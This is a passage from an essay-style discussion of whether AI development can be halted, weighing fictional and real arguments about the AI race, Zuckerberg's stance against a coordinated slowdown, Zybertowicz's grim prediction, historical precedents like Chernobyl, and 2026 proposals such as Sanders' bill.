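Growiec has two fictional AI developers make the case against a halt. If their company stopped, one of them says, Google would overtake it within months, with worse safety procedures. If the American president ordered everyone to stop, Chinese developers would win. A worldwide order would solve both problems, but they can't imagine the United Nations achieving one. The more worried of the two suggests an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since the Americans negotiated with the Soviets during the Cold War. His colleague considers this unrealistic. Growiec himself is less resigned than his characters and writes in his introduction that "there is still time to stop it".

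Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, denies that companies need to stop together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Zuckerberg replied that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months without asking anyone else to wait. This is a counterexample to the idea that no company can slow down alone. But delaying one product for a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the next generation of models, and holding a company liable after a catastrophe does little good if the catastrophe is large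 enough.

Zybertowicz's own answer to the problem of the race is bleak. *Cyber kontra real* suggests that Michalewski's paraphrase about a moderate catastrophe is close to Zybertowicz's view. In the passage Rosińska quotes, he says that people will sober up only after someone uses AI to start an "irresponsible little war" that kills a larger share of the population than the coronavirus did. As in his essay, this is a prediction, and nothing in the passage suggests that he wants the war.

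Michalewski called the idea naive because history is full of wars and people have learned nothing from them. That is too sweeping, since governments agreed on treaties about nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum, and Poland abandoned its half-built plant at Żarnowiec in 1990, after years of protest and with little money to finish it. But most countries with reactors kept them. Judging by this record, disasters often lead to new rules and occasionally to national halts, but not to a worldwide stop. An AI disaster could even speed up the race if governments concluded that they needed better AI to defend themselves. The first disaster also may not be small enough to learn from.

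To show that a halt could work, governments would have to establish that the United States and China will accept inspections of each other's data centres and that inspectors can detect a large training run that a country wants to hide.

By late 2026 both the calls for limits and the resistance to them had become mainstream, though nothing found links these people to Zybertowicz. Chrabota (2026), in *AI o krok od stanowienia śmiertelnego ryzyka dla ludzkości*, argued in the daily *Rzeczpospolita* that AI was approaching the danger the atom had posed and needed similar restrictions. He also quoted President Trump's reason for pressing on, that whoever has the advantage in AI will win. Growiec, who also advises Poland's central bank, had warned in *Świat ery AGI* (2025) that a digital utopia could easily turn into a dictatorship run by AI. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders called on 2 December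 for a halt to work on the most advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. Rzeczpospolita's *„Narodowy stan wyjątkowy”. Bernie Sanders chce ograniczeń dla sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) reports that a bill he had presented in September with Congressman Greg Casar would keep the halt in place until the country had federal oversight and safety rules. Zuckerberg still preferred to let each company set its own pace. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him close to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can".
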